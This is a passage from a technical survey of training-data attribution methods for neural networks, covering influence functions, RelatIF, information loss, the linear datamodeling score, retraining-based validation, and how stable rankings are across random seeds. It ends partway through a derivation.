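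Tailor and colleagues point out that information loss resembles RelatIF, whose size also does not depend on the label when the model has a single output. In that case, RelatIF's squared score is proportional to $a_i(x)^2/h_i$. Information loss has $1-h_i$ in place of $h_i$, so high leverage raises an example's score where RelatIF would lower it. Unlike information loss, RelatIF also has a sign, which shows whether an example pushed the prediction up or down.

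One experiment tested information loss on CIFAR-10 by adding a small black-and-white pattern to 50 training images from each class and relabelling them as the next class. For test images with the same pattern, information loss found all 50 relevant training images in its top 50. Influence with EK-FAC found only 5.8% of them, and TRAK found 0.9%.

This is probably partly because well-learned planted examples have small gradients, the problem that led Hammoudeh and Lowd to renormalised influence. But cosine similarity between the network's internal representations of the images, which uses neither gradients nor uncertainty, found 98.5%. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence for the information-theoretic part of the method.

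In another test, Tailor and colleagues removed the top-ranked examples, retrained, and counted how many correct predictions became wrong. Information loss did better than the existing methods on Fashion-MNIST, but TRAK came very close on CIFAR-10, and influence with EK-FAC tended to do better on a language task when few examples were removed. They restricted every method to examples from the test example's own class, which may have helped information loss.

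Unlike variance shares, information loss accounts for overlap between examples, since two near-copies reduce uncertainty little more than one does. But computing it requires conditioning on almost the whole data set, so Tailor and colleagues also use information gain, the drop in entropy from training on $S$ alone. They prove that the two criteria agree when the assumed noise is large. They choose examples one at a time and, after each choice, discount what the chosen example already explains about the prediction.

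The two criteria can still favour different examples. When Tailor and colleagues used them to choose 500 CIFAR-10 images for training a new network, information gain led to an accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 30.8% for random choice and 23.2% for influence with EK-FAC. Information loss did much worse than information gain. An example that is hard to replace in the full data set may be of little use in a small one. Much of influence's deficit came from choosing too many images from some classes. Choosing the same number from each class improved its results substantially, but information gain stayed ahead.

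## How closely influence scores match retraining

The accuracy of prediction intervals and variance shares built from influence depends on how closely influence scores match the results of retraining. The match is close for the mean of four numbers, but researchers have argued since 2020 about how close it is for deep networks and how to check it.

### Three tests

The most direct test is to pick some training examples, retrain the model without each one in turn, and correlate the actual changes in test loss with the predicted changes. Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted and actual changes follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only their order. Neither shows whether the predictions are all too large or too small by the same factor.

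Removal tests delete all the top-ranked examples at once, retrain, and compare the result with that of deleting the same number at random. The effects are larger and so easier to measure, but the test checks only the top of the ranking and can't show which of the deleted examples mattered.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK, tests all the scores together. Researchers draw $K$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_K$ of the training data and train a model on each. For every subset, they add up the scores of the examples in it. The LDS for one test example is the Spearman correlation $\rho$, taken across the subsets, between these sums and the retrained models' results:

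$$\text{LDS}(z_{\text{test}}) = \rho\left(\sum_{i\in S_k} I(z_{\text{test}}, z_i),\ \ -\ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{S_k})\right).$$

The minus sign is there because a positive score means a lower loss. Papers usually report the average over many test examples.

Take the data 0, 1, 2 and 9 again, with a test value of 2. The fit is 3, so the test gradient is 1 and the four scores are 3, 2, 1 and −6. There are six subsets of two values:

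| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted order | Retrained mean | Test loss | True order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 3 |
| 0, 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 0, 9 | −3 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.125 | 4 |
| 1, 9 | −4 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 2, 9 | −5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6.125 | 6 |

The two orders differ by 2 places in two rows, so the squared differences add up to 8 and the LDS is $1 - 6\cdot 8/(6\cdot 35) = 0.77$. The original fit lies above the test value, so anything that lowers the fit gets a helpful influence score, but the subset 0, 1 lowers it too far. With a test value of 0, no subset overshoots and the LDS is 1.

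### Noise in the tests

All three tests are noisy. Even if scores and results are unrelated, a Spearman correlation over $K$ pairs has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{K-1}$. That is 0.10 for 100 subsets, 0.16 for 40 removed examples and 0.23 for 20. Averaging an LDS over thousands of test images reduces the noise less than averaging independent results would, because the same $K$ retrained models are used for every image.

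Training randomness also puts a ceiling on the LDS. Let $V_{\text{data}}$ be the variance in a test result that comes from the choice of subset, and $V_{\text{seed}}$ the variance that comes from chance in training. Even a method that predicts the data's effect perfectly has an expected correlation of only about

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{data}}}{V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{seed}}/R}}$$

if researchers average $R$ training runs for each subset. In the reweighting experiment by Jain and Bates, seeds contributed about five times as much uncertainty as the data. With the same ratio here, a perfect method would score 0.41 with one run per subset and 0.82 with ten. A low LDS can therefore come from poor scores or from noisy retraining, and the number alone doesn't tell us which.

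### The fragility dispute

Koh and Liang reported that influence scores agreed well with retraining for a convolutional network with about 2,600 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) asked whether this holds for larger networks.

The first experiments used the Iris data, which contain measurements of 150 flowers, and networks small enough that the Hessian could be computed exactly. For a network with one hidden layer, trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, and the correlation fell to 0.51 even with damping. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when the hidden layer was widened from 8 to 50 units, and adding layers lowered it too.

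They then trained standard image networks. For each network they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most influence on it. To save time they did not retrain from scratch: they removed an image and continued from the trained parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. These are the Spearman correlations, with the networks in rough order of depth:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
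|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, influence scores become less accurate as networks get deeper on both data sets. The evidence that weight decay helps is weaker, since three of the five CIFAR-10 networks had more accurate scores without it. Each figure comes from one test image and 40 removals, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little. For the small convolutional network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

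On ImageNet, with 1.2 million images, the correlations between influence scores and retraining results were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues suspected that the retraining was unreliable as well as the scores, so they continued training for the same two epochs (passes through the data) without removing any images. The loss on one test image fell by 0.68. Removing one image in 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss that much, so their "ground truth" probably reflected the extra training.

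Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that the validation procedure might be causing the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random initialisations and found no significant effect of depth or width on the correlation. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

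Their experiment was easier, however, because they computed influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, fitting the last layer with cross-entropy loss is a convex problem, so influence functions should work at any depth. Their correlations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 still fell sharply as the networks grew.

Epifano and colleagues also objected to Spearman correlation because it ignores the size of the influence. They showed two cases that both scored about 0.85, although the estimated sizes were close to the true ones in only one. The objection is fair, but it can't explain low correlations, because ignoring size makes influence functions look better than they are. Their objection to retraining from the trained parameters is stronger. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped about on MNIST, which suggests that the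 MNIST network had left its original minimum.

### What the scores estimate in an unfinished network

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explained much of the disagreement between influence scores and retraining. They started from full retraining, made one change at a time until they reached the influence estimate, and measured how far each change moved the network's outputs on the training data.

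| Change | Name of the resulting difference |
|---|---|
| Start from the trained parameters instead of from scratch | Warm-start gap |
| Penalise movement away from those parameters, as damping does | Proximity gap |
| Penalise changes in the network's outputs instead of minimising the training loss | Non-convergence gap |
| Replace the network and loss with local approximations | Linearisation error |
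| Compute the inverse product approximately, with LiSSA | Solver error |

For regularised logistic regression, all five sources of error were small. For neural networks, including convolutional ones and a small transformer, the three gaps accounted for most of the error, and linearisation and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller. The influence calculation was therefore fairly accurate, but it solved a different problem from retraining.

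Bae and colleagues call the solution to that problem the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum. The PBRF gives the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n D_j(\theta) + e\,\ell(z_i,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left\|\theta-\theta^s\right\|^2,$$

with $e = -1/n$ for removal. The term $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence. If $y$ is the network's output on $z_j$, $y^s$ its output at $\theta^s$, and $\ell_j$ the loss as a function of that output, then

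$$D_j = \ell_j(y) - \ell_j(y^s) - \nabla\ell_j(y^s)^\top(y - y^s).$$

This subtracts the tangent to the loss at the current output, leaving only the curved part, which is zero at $y^s$ and never negative for the usual losses. For half the squared error, it is $\frac{1}{2}(y-y^s)^2$. The true label drops out, so the first term is smallest when the network keeps its current predictions, right or wrong.

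At $e=0$, $\theta^s$ minimises this objective however early training stopped. We can therefore differentiate just as in the original derivation, which gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{de} = -(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i.$$

The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ appears because $D_j$ has zero slope at $y^s$, which removes every term containing the network's second derivatives. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the damped Gauss–Newton score, which began as a convenient fix for the old objective, is the exact influence on this new one.

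Suppose that training on 0, 1, 2 and 9 stopped at a fit of 2 instead of reaching 3, and set $\lambda$ to zero.

| Value removed | Influence estimate | PBRF | Training to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.33 |
| 9 | 0.25 | −0.33 | 1 |

Removing the value 2 and training to the minimum raises the fit by 1.33. The extra training accounts for 1 of that increase, and the removal accounts for the other 0.33. The PBRF leaves out the extra training. It also leaves out the effect of the removal, because a fit of 2 already matches the removed value exactly.

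To test how closely influence estimates match retraining, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random images, one at a time, from a tenth of MNIST. The table gives Spearman correlations between the estimates and each kind of result.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Continued from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
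| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, no value in the first column is distinguishable from zero. The values in the second column are mostly lower than those of Basu and colleagues, probably in part because random images have smaller effects than the 40 most influential ones. Bae and colleagues also found no strong relationship between depth and the size of the gaps, but weight decay reduced all the gaps. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap.

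They conclude that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, and that the effect of extra training is only a nuisance. The second claim is reasonable for the non-convergence gap but doesn't cover the warm-start gap, because someone who asks for a leave-one-out effect wants to know what a network trained from scratch without the example would have predicted.

For a reader who wants the leave-one-out answer, a deep network's influence score is at best a guide to which examples to test. A good match with the PBRF shows only that the software computed the score correctly. Getting the leave-one-out answer requires training several times with the example and several times without it, so that chance differences average out. With a large training set, the effect of one example may still be too small to detect, and removing a group is then more practical. The main exception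 is regularised logistic regression, including a final layer fitted to fixed features, where the score itself is usually a good answer.

The PBRF has become the standard interpretation. Grosse and colleagues used it for large language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* introduces it as a response to the original formula's poor performance in practice.

### Sampling instead of inverting a matrix

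Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse Hessian altogether. They sample many slightly different parameter settings around the trained network and record the loss on every example at each one. If the losses on $z_i$ and $z_{\text{test}}$ tend to rise and fall together, training more on $z_i$ should help with $z_{\text{test}}$. With the sign convention used here, the score is

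$$\operatorname{Cov}_\gamma\left(\ell(z_i,\theta),\ \ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\right),$$

where the parameters follow a distribution with density proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\sum_j \ell(z_j,\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\right).$$

Kreer and colleagues draw samples by taking ordinary gradient steps and adding random noise. The constant $\gamma$ keeps the samples close to the trained network and acts as damping.

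When the losses are nearly linear over the sampled region, the covariance reduces to the damped influence function divided by $n$. For the value 9 and a test value of 0, with $\gamma = 0$, the covariance is −4.47 and influence divided by $n$ is −4.5. Removing the 9 lowers the test loss by 4. The covariance is slightly closer to this change because it includes some of the curvature of the losses.

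Kreer and colleagues compared the method with EK-FAC on CIFAR-10, using a network with two million parameters and 100 retrained models, and repeated the whole experiment with five seeds. The two had similar LDS values throughout. The Bayesian version was slightly ahead on small data sets and slightly behind on larger ones, and both beat TRAK and plain gradient products. (TRAK used a single model here, although it normally averages over several.)

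On a language model with 14 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the Bayesian method's best LDS in a wide search over settings was 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for plain gradient products. Kreer and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling, so the method replaces one numerical problem with another. On models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, it was as much as 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries, but they did not retrain models at that size to check the scores.

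In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the methods had similar LDS values within each seed, but the values changed substantially from one seed to the next. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either LDS is unreliable or influence functions miss the true effects of training examples. The noise ceiling described earlier could also produce this pattern, since noisier retraining lowers every method's score.

Their formula also differs from the usual LDS. As printed, it computes the correlation across test examples within each subset, then averages over subsets. Suppose a method gave every training example the same score for a given test image, equal to the original model's loss on that image. These scores would contain no information about the training examples, but they could do well on this measure because images that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. On the usual LDS they would do no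 better than chance. If the code follows the printed formula, the reported LDS values are not comparable with those in other papers.

### Errors along the training path

TracIn and related methods use information from throughout training, not only from the final model. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured where these methods' errors come from. They compared the methods' estimates with the effect of leaving an example out of a single update in an otherwise identical run, so chance differences between runs barely affected the comparison.

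For an example used at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps, the standard estimate of the rise in test loss is

$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_s).$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ the Hessian at step $t$. The product carries the initial disturbance through every later step. This formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train most modern networks with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and measured the Spearman correlation between each formula's estimates and the true effects.

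| Model and data | Plain formula, highest rate | AdamW formula, highest rate | Plain formula, lowest rate | AdamW formula, lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case. In a closer analysis of the perceptron, most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation of how the parameters move, and little came from floating-point rounding and similar hardware effects. The approximation error at each step grows with the learning rate, and errors accumulate over the remaining steps. The best results therefore come from runs in which the network changed least. At the highest learning rates, even a formula that follows the actual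 run can rank examples badly.

### Choosing the counterfactual

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that methods often disagree because they estimate different quantities. A complete definition of influence has to specify the behaviour to explain, the change to the training example, and the training that follows the change. To separate the effect of these choices from approximation error, they used regularised logistic regression on clothing pictures. This model has a single best fit, so they could compute each quantity accurately.

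The ranking of training examples depended on the measure of the model's behaviour. The loss and the log-odds of the correct class gave identical rankings, because one always falls when the other rises. The logit, the raw output for that class before conversion to a probability, gave a very different ranking. A training example can raise the logit for "shirt" without making the classifier any more likely to choose "shirt" if it raises the logit for "coat" by the same amount.

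Removing an example also produced a different ranking from giving it more weight. The choice of training process made the largest difference. Rankings based on one gradient step were close to those based on five, but nearly uncorrelated with those based on the inverse Hessian. A product of gradients and an influence function can therefore rank examples very differently, even when the problem is convex and neither calculation has a numerical error.

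Li and colleagues then held the definition fixed and compared each approximation with its own exact reference. Agreement fell as the gradient step or the change in weight grew. The logit was an exception for gradient steps because it is linear in the parameters of logistic regression. Comparing a score with the wrong reference, as the early tests of deep networks did, mixes this approximation error with the difference in definition.

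### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the change in weight directly for language models. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on instructions and answers, and studied abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer). They used EK-FAC and 300 example questions to rank the training examples by their influence on abstention. They then changed the 2.5% of the data at each end of the ranking and fine-tuned again from the same starting model, with the data in the same order.

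Deleting the supposedly harmful examples, or doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful ones, should have made the models abstain more. The effects were weak and unstable, and some went the wrong way. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either. Influence scores are meant to predict the effect of such interventions, so this is a clear failure in a realistic setting, although changing 2.5% of the data is far from the infinitesimal change assumed in the derivation.

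Luo and colleagues next kept the selected instructions and rewrote the answers. The models abstained more when the new answers were abstentions and less when they were attempts to answer. Training on refusals should teach a model to refuse, but rewriting random examples had a smaller and less lasting effect, so the ranking did find instructions whose answers matter. However, it did not reliably predict the effect of removing the original answers.

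By contrast, removing a similar share of the corpus had a clear effect in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. The results may differ because Luo and colleagues' models had already learned from a huge pretraining corpus, which deleting fine-tuning data does not change.

### RelatIF and the size of a removal effect

None of the retraining experiments by Basu, Epifano, Bae, Deng or Luo and their colleagues tests RelatIF. Bae and colleagues cite it but evaluate only plain influence. Kreer and colleagues come closest by also defining a normalised score, which divides the covariance by the standard deviations of both losses. When the losses are nearly linear, this score gives the same ranking as $\ell$-RelatIF. They use it mainly to display examples. In describing their language-model test, they mention a correlation matrix in one place and covariances in another, so it isn't clear whether the LDS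 of 0.11 is for the normalised score.

The group removals in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tested relative scores, but they provide little evidence about the size of any single example's effect. To estimate that size, a user has to multiply the example's $\ell$-RelatIF score by the square root of its self-influence and divide by $n$. This can reverse the order of two examples. An example with a relative score of 1 and a self-influence of 0.01 has a predicted effect of $0.1/n$. One with a relative score of 0.5 and a self-influence of 100 ranks lower, but its predicted effect is $5/n$, which is fifty times as large.

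A high LDS does not guarantee that a method scores individual examples accurately. For the test value of 2 in the four-number data, both forms of RelatIF turn the scores 3, 2, 1 and −6 into 1, 1, 1 and −1. The LDS rises from 0.77 to 0.88 because the tied scores avoid the mistakes that plain influence makes among the subsets without the 9. But RelatIF scores the 0 and the 2 equally, even though removing the 0 raises the test loss by 1.5 and removing the 2 raises it by only 0.39.

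In the terms of Li and colleagues, RelatIF specifies a different change to the data. Removal reduces every example's weight by the same amount, $1/n$, whereas $\ell$-RelatIF changes each weight as far as its limit on change to the whole model allows. A matching test would apply those unequal changes, retrain, and compare the results. Deletion often can't replace this test, because reaching the common limit may require removing more weight than a well-fitted example has.

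## Whether the rankings repeat from one training run to the next

Training the same network on the same data with different random seeds produces different parameters, and therefore different gradients, Hessians and influence scores. The lists of the five most influential examples from two runs may have little in common. Leave-one-out effects measured by actual retraining also change with the seed, so the approximations in influence methods are not the only cause. How much this matters depends on whether the scores are used to explain one trained model or to choose data for the next one.

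### Measuring stability

Spearman correlation, computed here over all the training examples, is 1 when two runs rank them identically and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The overlap of the top $k$ is the share of one run's $k$ highest-ranked examples that also appear in the other run's top $k$. Some papers use Jaccard similarity instead, which divides the number of shared examples by the number that appear in either list. Two top tens with five examples in common have an overlap of 50% and a Jaccard similarity of 5/15, or 33%.

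Two runs can produce highly correlated rankings that share none of their top five examples. Suppose a second run ranks 1,000 examples exactly as the first did, except that the top five swap places with the next five. The two top fives don't overlap, but the Spearman correlation is still above 0.99999 because only ten examples moved, each by five places. Conversely, if two runs agree on the top ten and order the other 990 examples at random, the correlation is only about 0.03. Someone who will look at five explanatory examples therefore needs to know the overlap of the top five.

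The coefficient of variation for a single example is the standard deviation of its score across runs, divided by the absolute value of its mean score. An example with scores of 1, 2 and 3 in three runs has a coefficient of 0.5. One with scores of −1, 0 and 1.3 has a similar spread but a coefficient of 11.5, because its mean is close to zero. The coefficient also doesn't measure changes in order. If every score doubles from one run to the next, all the coefficients are large but the ranking stays the same.

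### How noise reorders examples

Suppose that the scores of two examples vary from run to run with independent, normally distributed noise, and that their true effects differ by 0.2 standard deviations of that noise. The difference between the two scores has a noise level of $\sqrt{2}$ standard deviations. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of getting the order right after averaging $R$ runs is

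$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.2\sqrt{R}}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

A single run puts the two examples in the right order 56% of the time, barely better than chance. This rises to 67% with ten runs and 92% with 100. The order is more stable if the noise tends to push both examples in the same direction. With a noise correlation of 0.9, a single run gets the order right 67% of the time.

A similar formula covers the whole ranking. If scores from two single runs have correlation $r$ and the noise is independent between runs, two separate averages of $R$ runs have correlation

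$$\frac{Rr}{1+(R-1)r}.$$

Reaching a correlation of 0.9 takes 9 runs when $r = 0.5$ and 216 runs when $r = 0.04$.

### What early seed studies found

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s (MNIST) or As from Bs (CoMNIST), with 800 to 1,000 training examples. They varied the initialisation, the order of the data or the batch size, and kept everything else fixed. For each of 200 test images, they compared the scores of all training examples between pairs of runs. These are the average results for different initialisations:

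| Method | MNIST, rank correlation | MNIST, overlap of top tenth | CoMNIST, rank correlation | CoMNIST, overlap of top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% | 0.00 | 12% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 26% | 0.00 | 27% |
| TracIn | 0.83 | 56% | 0.94 | 63% |
| Gradient product | 0.66 | 59% | 0.91 | 63% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87 | 55% | 0.82 | 35% |

The table shows extreme sensitivity to chance only for leave-one-out retraining and influence functions, although K and Søgaard attribute it to all the methods. The low figures for leave-one-out retraining are not very surprising, because the networks were 95% to 100% accurate on an easy task, so removing one example in a thousand had almost no measurable effect.

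Between runs, influence functions show an overlap well above the 10% expected by chance, but no correlation. Outliers could produce this pattern. Suppose a fifth of the examples always have large scores, but chance decides in each run whether each of those scores is positive or negative, so the same example can look helpful in one run and harmful in the next. The top tenths of two runs would then overlap by about 50%, with a correlation of zero.

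Gradient cosine has the opposite problem on CoMNIST, where the correlation is 0.82 but the top tenths overlap by only 35%. With two classes, a method can get a high correlation by ranking one class above the other. If two runs agreed on which class ranked higher but ordered the examples within each class at random, the correlation would be 0.75 and the top tenths would overlap by 20%. Much of the apparent stability may therefore come from class labels, which are available without computing any scores.

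A stable ranking can also be inaccurate. BM25 gives the same ranking for every training run because it doesn't use the model. K and Søgaard report that some of the most stable methods they tested, including both gradient baselines, did worst at finding examples planted by an attacker.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested which effects can be distinguished from the variation between training runs. They trained networks from ten seeds with and without each training example and kept the last five checkpoints of every run. They used training sets of only 150 MNIST images from three classes or 500 CIFAR-10 images, so they could test every pair of a training image and a test image. For each pair they computed a p-value, which is low when the average effect is large compared with the variation between runs. The table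 gives the average p-values for a two-layer convolutional network.

| Data and source of chance | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Gradient product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, initialisation | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, batches only | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, initialisation | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, batches only | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

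Initialisation caused more variation than batch composition. Larger models were also noisier. When only the batches varied, the average p-value for leave-one-out effects on MNIST rose from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.370 for three layers and 0.786 for a vision transformer. Pairs with a clear effect were rare but appeared in most of the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using attribution only for such pairs.

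The p-values are unreliable. If no example had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of about 0.5, so an average of 0.692 is suspicious. The runs with and without an example started from the same initial parameters, which cancels much of the chance variation in the average effect, but the test estimates that variation by comparing every run with every other, so it can overstate it. The test also treats 2,500 comparisons between checkpoints as independent, although they come from only 20 runs, and this understates the variation. The table is therefore more useful for comparing noise between settings than for counting real effects.

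Nguyen and colleagues also found that no method's average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effects. However, for every method except gradient cosine, the scores varied most for the pairs whose leave-one-out effects varied most. Users could therefore spot unreliable effects by measuring how much a low-compute score varies over several seeds.

Changing the test input can also reorder the examples. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made imperceptible, targeted changes to test images. The predicted class stayed the same, but on average only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five.

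### Ranking examples when effects vary

More runs give a better estimate of an average effect, but the average may not be what a user needs. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, describe a case where removing one training example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and does nothing in the rest. The average effects are equal, but someone who plans to retrain once should probably remove the first example, while someone who plans to train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

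Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily one could tell from the results of training whether an example had been in the data. Training many times with the example and many times without it gives two distributions of test loss. The example has a Gaussian influence of $\mu$ if telling these distributions apart is as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean $\mu$, both with standard deviation 1. The best guess from a single run about whether the example was included is right 54% of the time when $\mu = 0.2$ and 84% of the time when $\mu = 2$.

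They argue that $\mu$ alone is enough to rank examples because training consists of many small, similar steps, whose combined effect approaches this Gaussian form. The argument resembles the central limit theorem. But an effect that appears in only a tenth of runs does not have that form, so the argument excludes the difficult case in their example and provides no way to rank it.

Estimating $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so Panda and colleagues' algorithm, f-INE, uses the steps of one run in place of separate runs. At each epoch, it compares the test gradient with the gradients of one batch that includes the example and one that doesn't. It then measures how well a threshold separates the two sets of comparisons. Panda and colleagues describe this as needing a single training run, although the algorithm also trains a second network to cancel out shared trends.

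f-INE was tested on Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on a set of instructions that included 50 planted ones with answers biased against Joe Biden and another 50 with biased answers about abortion. It was compared with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that averages the cosine similarities between gradients over checkpoints. The coefficient of variation over three seeds, averaged across the full data set, was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted instructions about Biden, compared with 44% for LESS.

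The 64% may overstate the gain in stability. Average cosines are often close to zero, which inflates their coefficients of variation. f-INE tries many thresholds and keeps the $\mu$ furthest from zero, which lowers the coefficient whenever the sign stays the same, even if the ranking is no more repeatable. Panda and colleagues give better evidence from a small network trained on MNIST. They compared the selected examples by Jaccard similarity, and f-INE was much more consistent than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn. They also swapped the first two images of a class in the data order. Under the existing methods, an image had high influence when it came first and much less when it came second.

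### Averaging over runs

Averaging scores across runs makes most sense for someone choosing data for a new model. The new model will have a different seed, so an effect that appeared only in the old run is no reason to keep or delete an example. Unstable scores are therefore bad estimates for this purpose. They are also bad estimates for finding wrong labels, because whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on the run. If a label is flagged in one run but not in another, one of the two results is wrong.

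K and Søgaard recommend averaging and report that it made every method much more stable. It also helped the methods find planted examples, and averaged TracIn scores did best on both data sets.

*SCARV* (2026) tests averaging on text data with many duplicates and paraphrases. Sentences with nearly the same meaning should have similar scores, but chance can put one far above another. The method computes scores with five seeds, moves the scores of similar sentences towards a shared value within each run, and takes the median over the runs. The table gives the rank correlation between single runs and between final rankings from separate groups of five runs.

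| Task | Score | One run | Median of five | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Loss | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Paraphrases | Loss | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Inference between sentences | Loss | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Inference between sentences | TracIn-style | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Most of the gain comes from the repeated runs, as *SCARV* acknowledges. The formula for independent noise predicts much of it. The median of five normally distributed scores is about as precise as the mean of 3.5 such scores, so the formula predicts correlations of 0.84 for the film reviews and 0.64 for the loss in the inference task. The measured correlations were 0.84 and 0.63. Grouping similar sentences added little and made the film-review ranking less stable.

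Part of the full method's stability also comes from how it calculates scores, because a fifth of each score before grouping is the sentence's distance from its nearest neighbours, and the formula for that distance doesn't depend on the seed. Most of the experiments used logistic regression on word counts, where different seeds can't lead to separate minima as they can in deep networks. *SCARV* reports the same pattern in a smaller set of tests on a fine-tuned language model.

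The main objection to averaging is the amount of compute it takes. Leave-one-out effects on MNIST had a correlation of 0.04 between runs, so by the formula a stable ranking would require averaging about 200 runs for every removed example. Averaging gradient-based scores needs only one trained network per seed, but training even ten copies of a large language model would take a prohibitive amount of compute. Averaging also doesn't make small effects larger, so even a perfectly repeatable ranking may order examples by differences too small to matter.

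### Predicting the distribution of outputs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the data. Attribution then means predicting how removing an example would change the distribution of outputs. This is most useful to people who care about reliability as well as average performance, such as a developer whose model works after some training runs and fails after others.

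An example can have a large effect on the distribution without changing the average. Suppose the test loss is always 1 with the example in the data. Without it, the loss is 0 in half the runs and 2 in the other half. Removing the example leaves the average loss unchanged but makes the loss vary between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues measure such changes by the difference in variance or the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The version they use gives a distance of 1 here.

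In a small regression problem, different training points had the largest effect on the average prediction and on the distribution of predictions. Removing the second point shifted the average only modestly but sharply increased the spread. On MNIST, influence functions were used to choose images whose removal should reduce the variance between runs, and retraining without those images did reduce it.

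Their theory also explains why influence functions can be meaningful for networks with many minima. The original derivation assumes a single best fit. The new one follows the effect of an example through training. If $z_i$ has extra weight $e$, each step of gradient descent is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\left(\nabla L(\theta_t) + e\,\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_t)\right),$$

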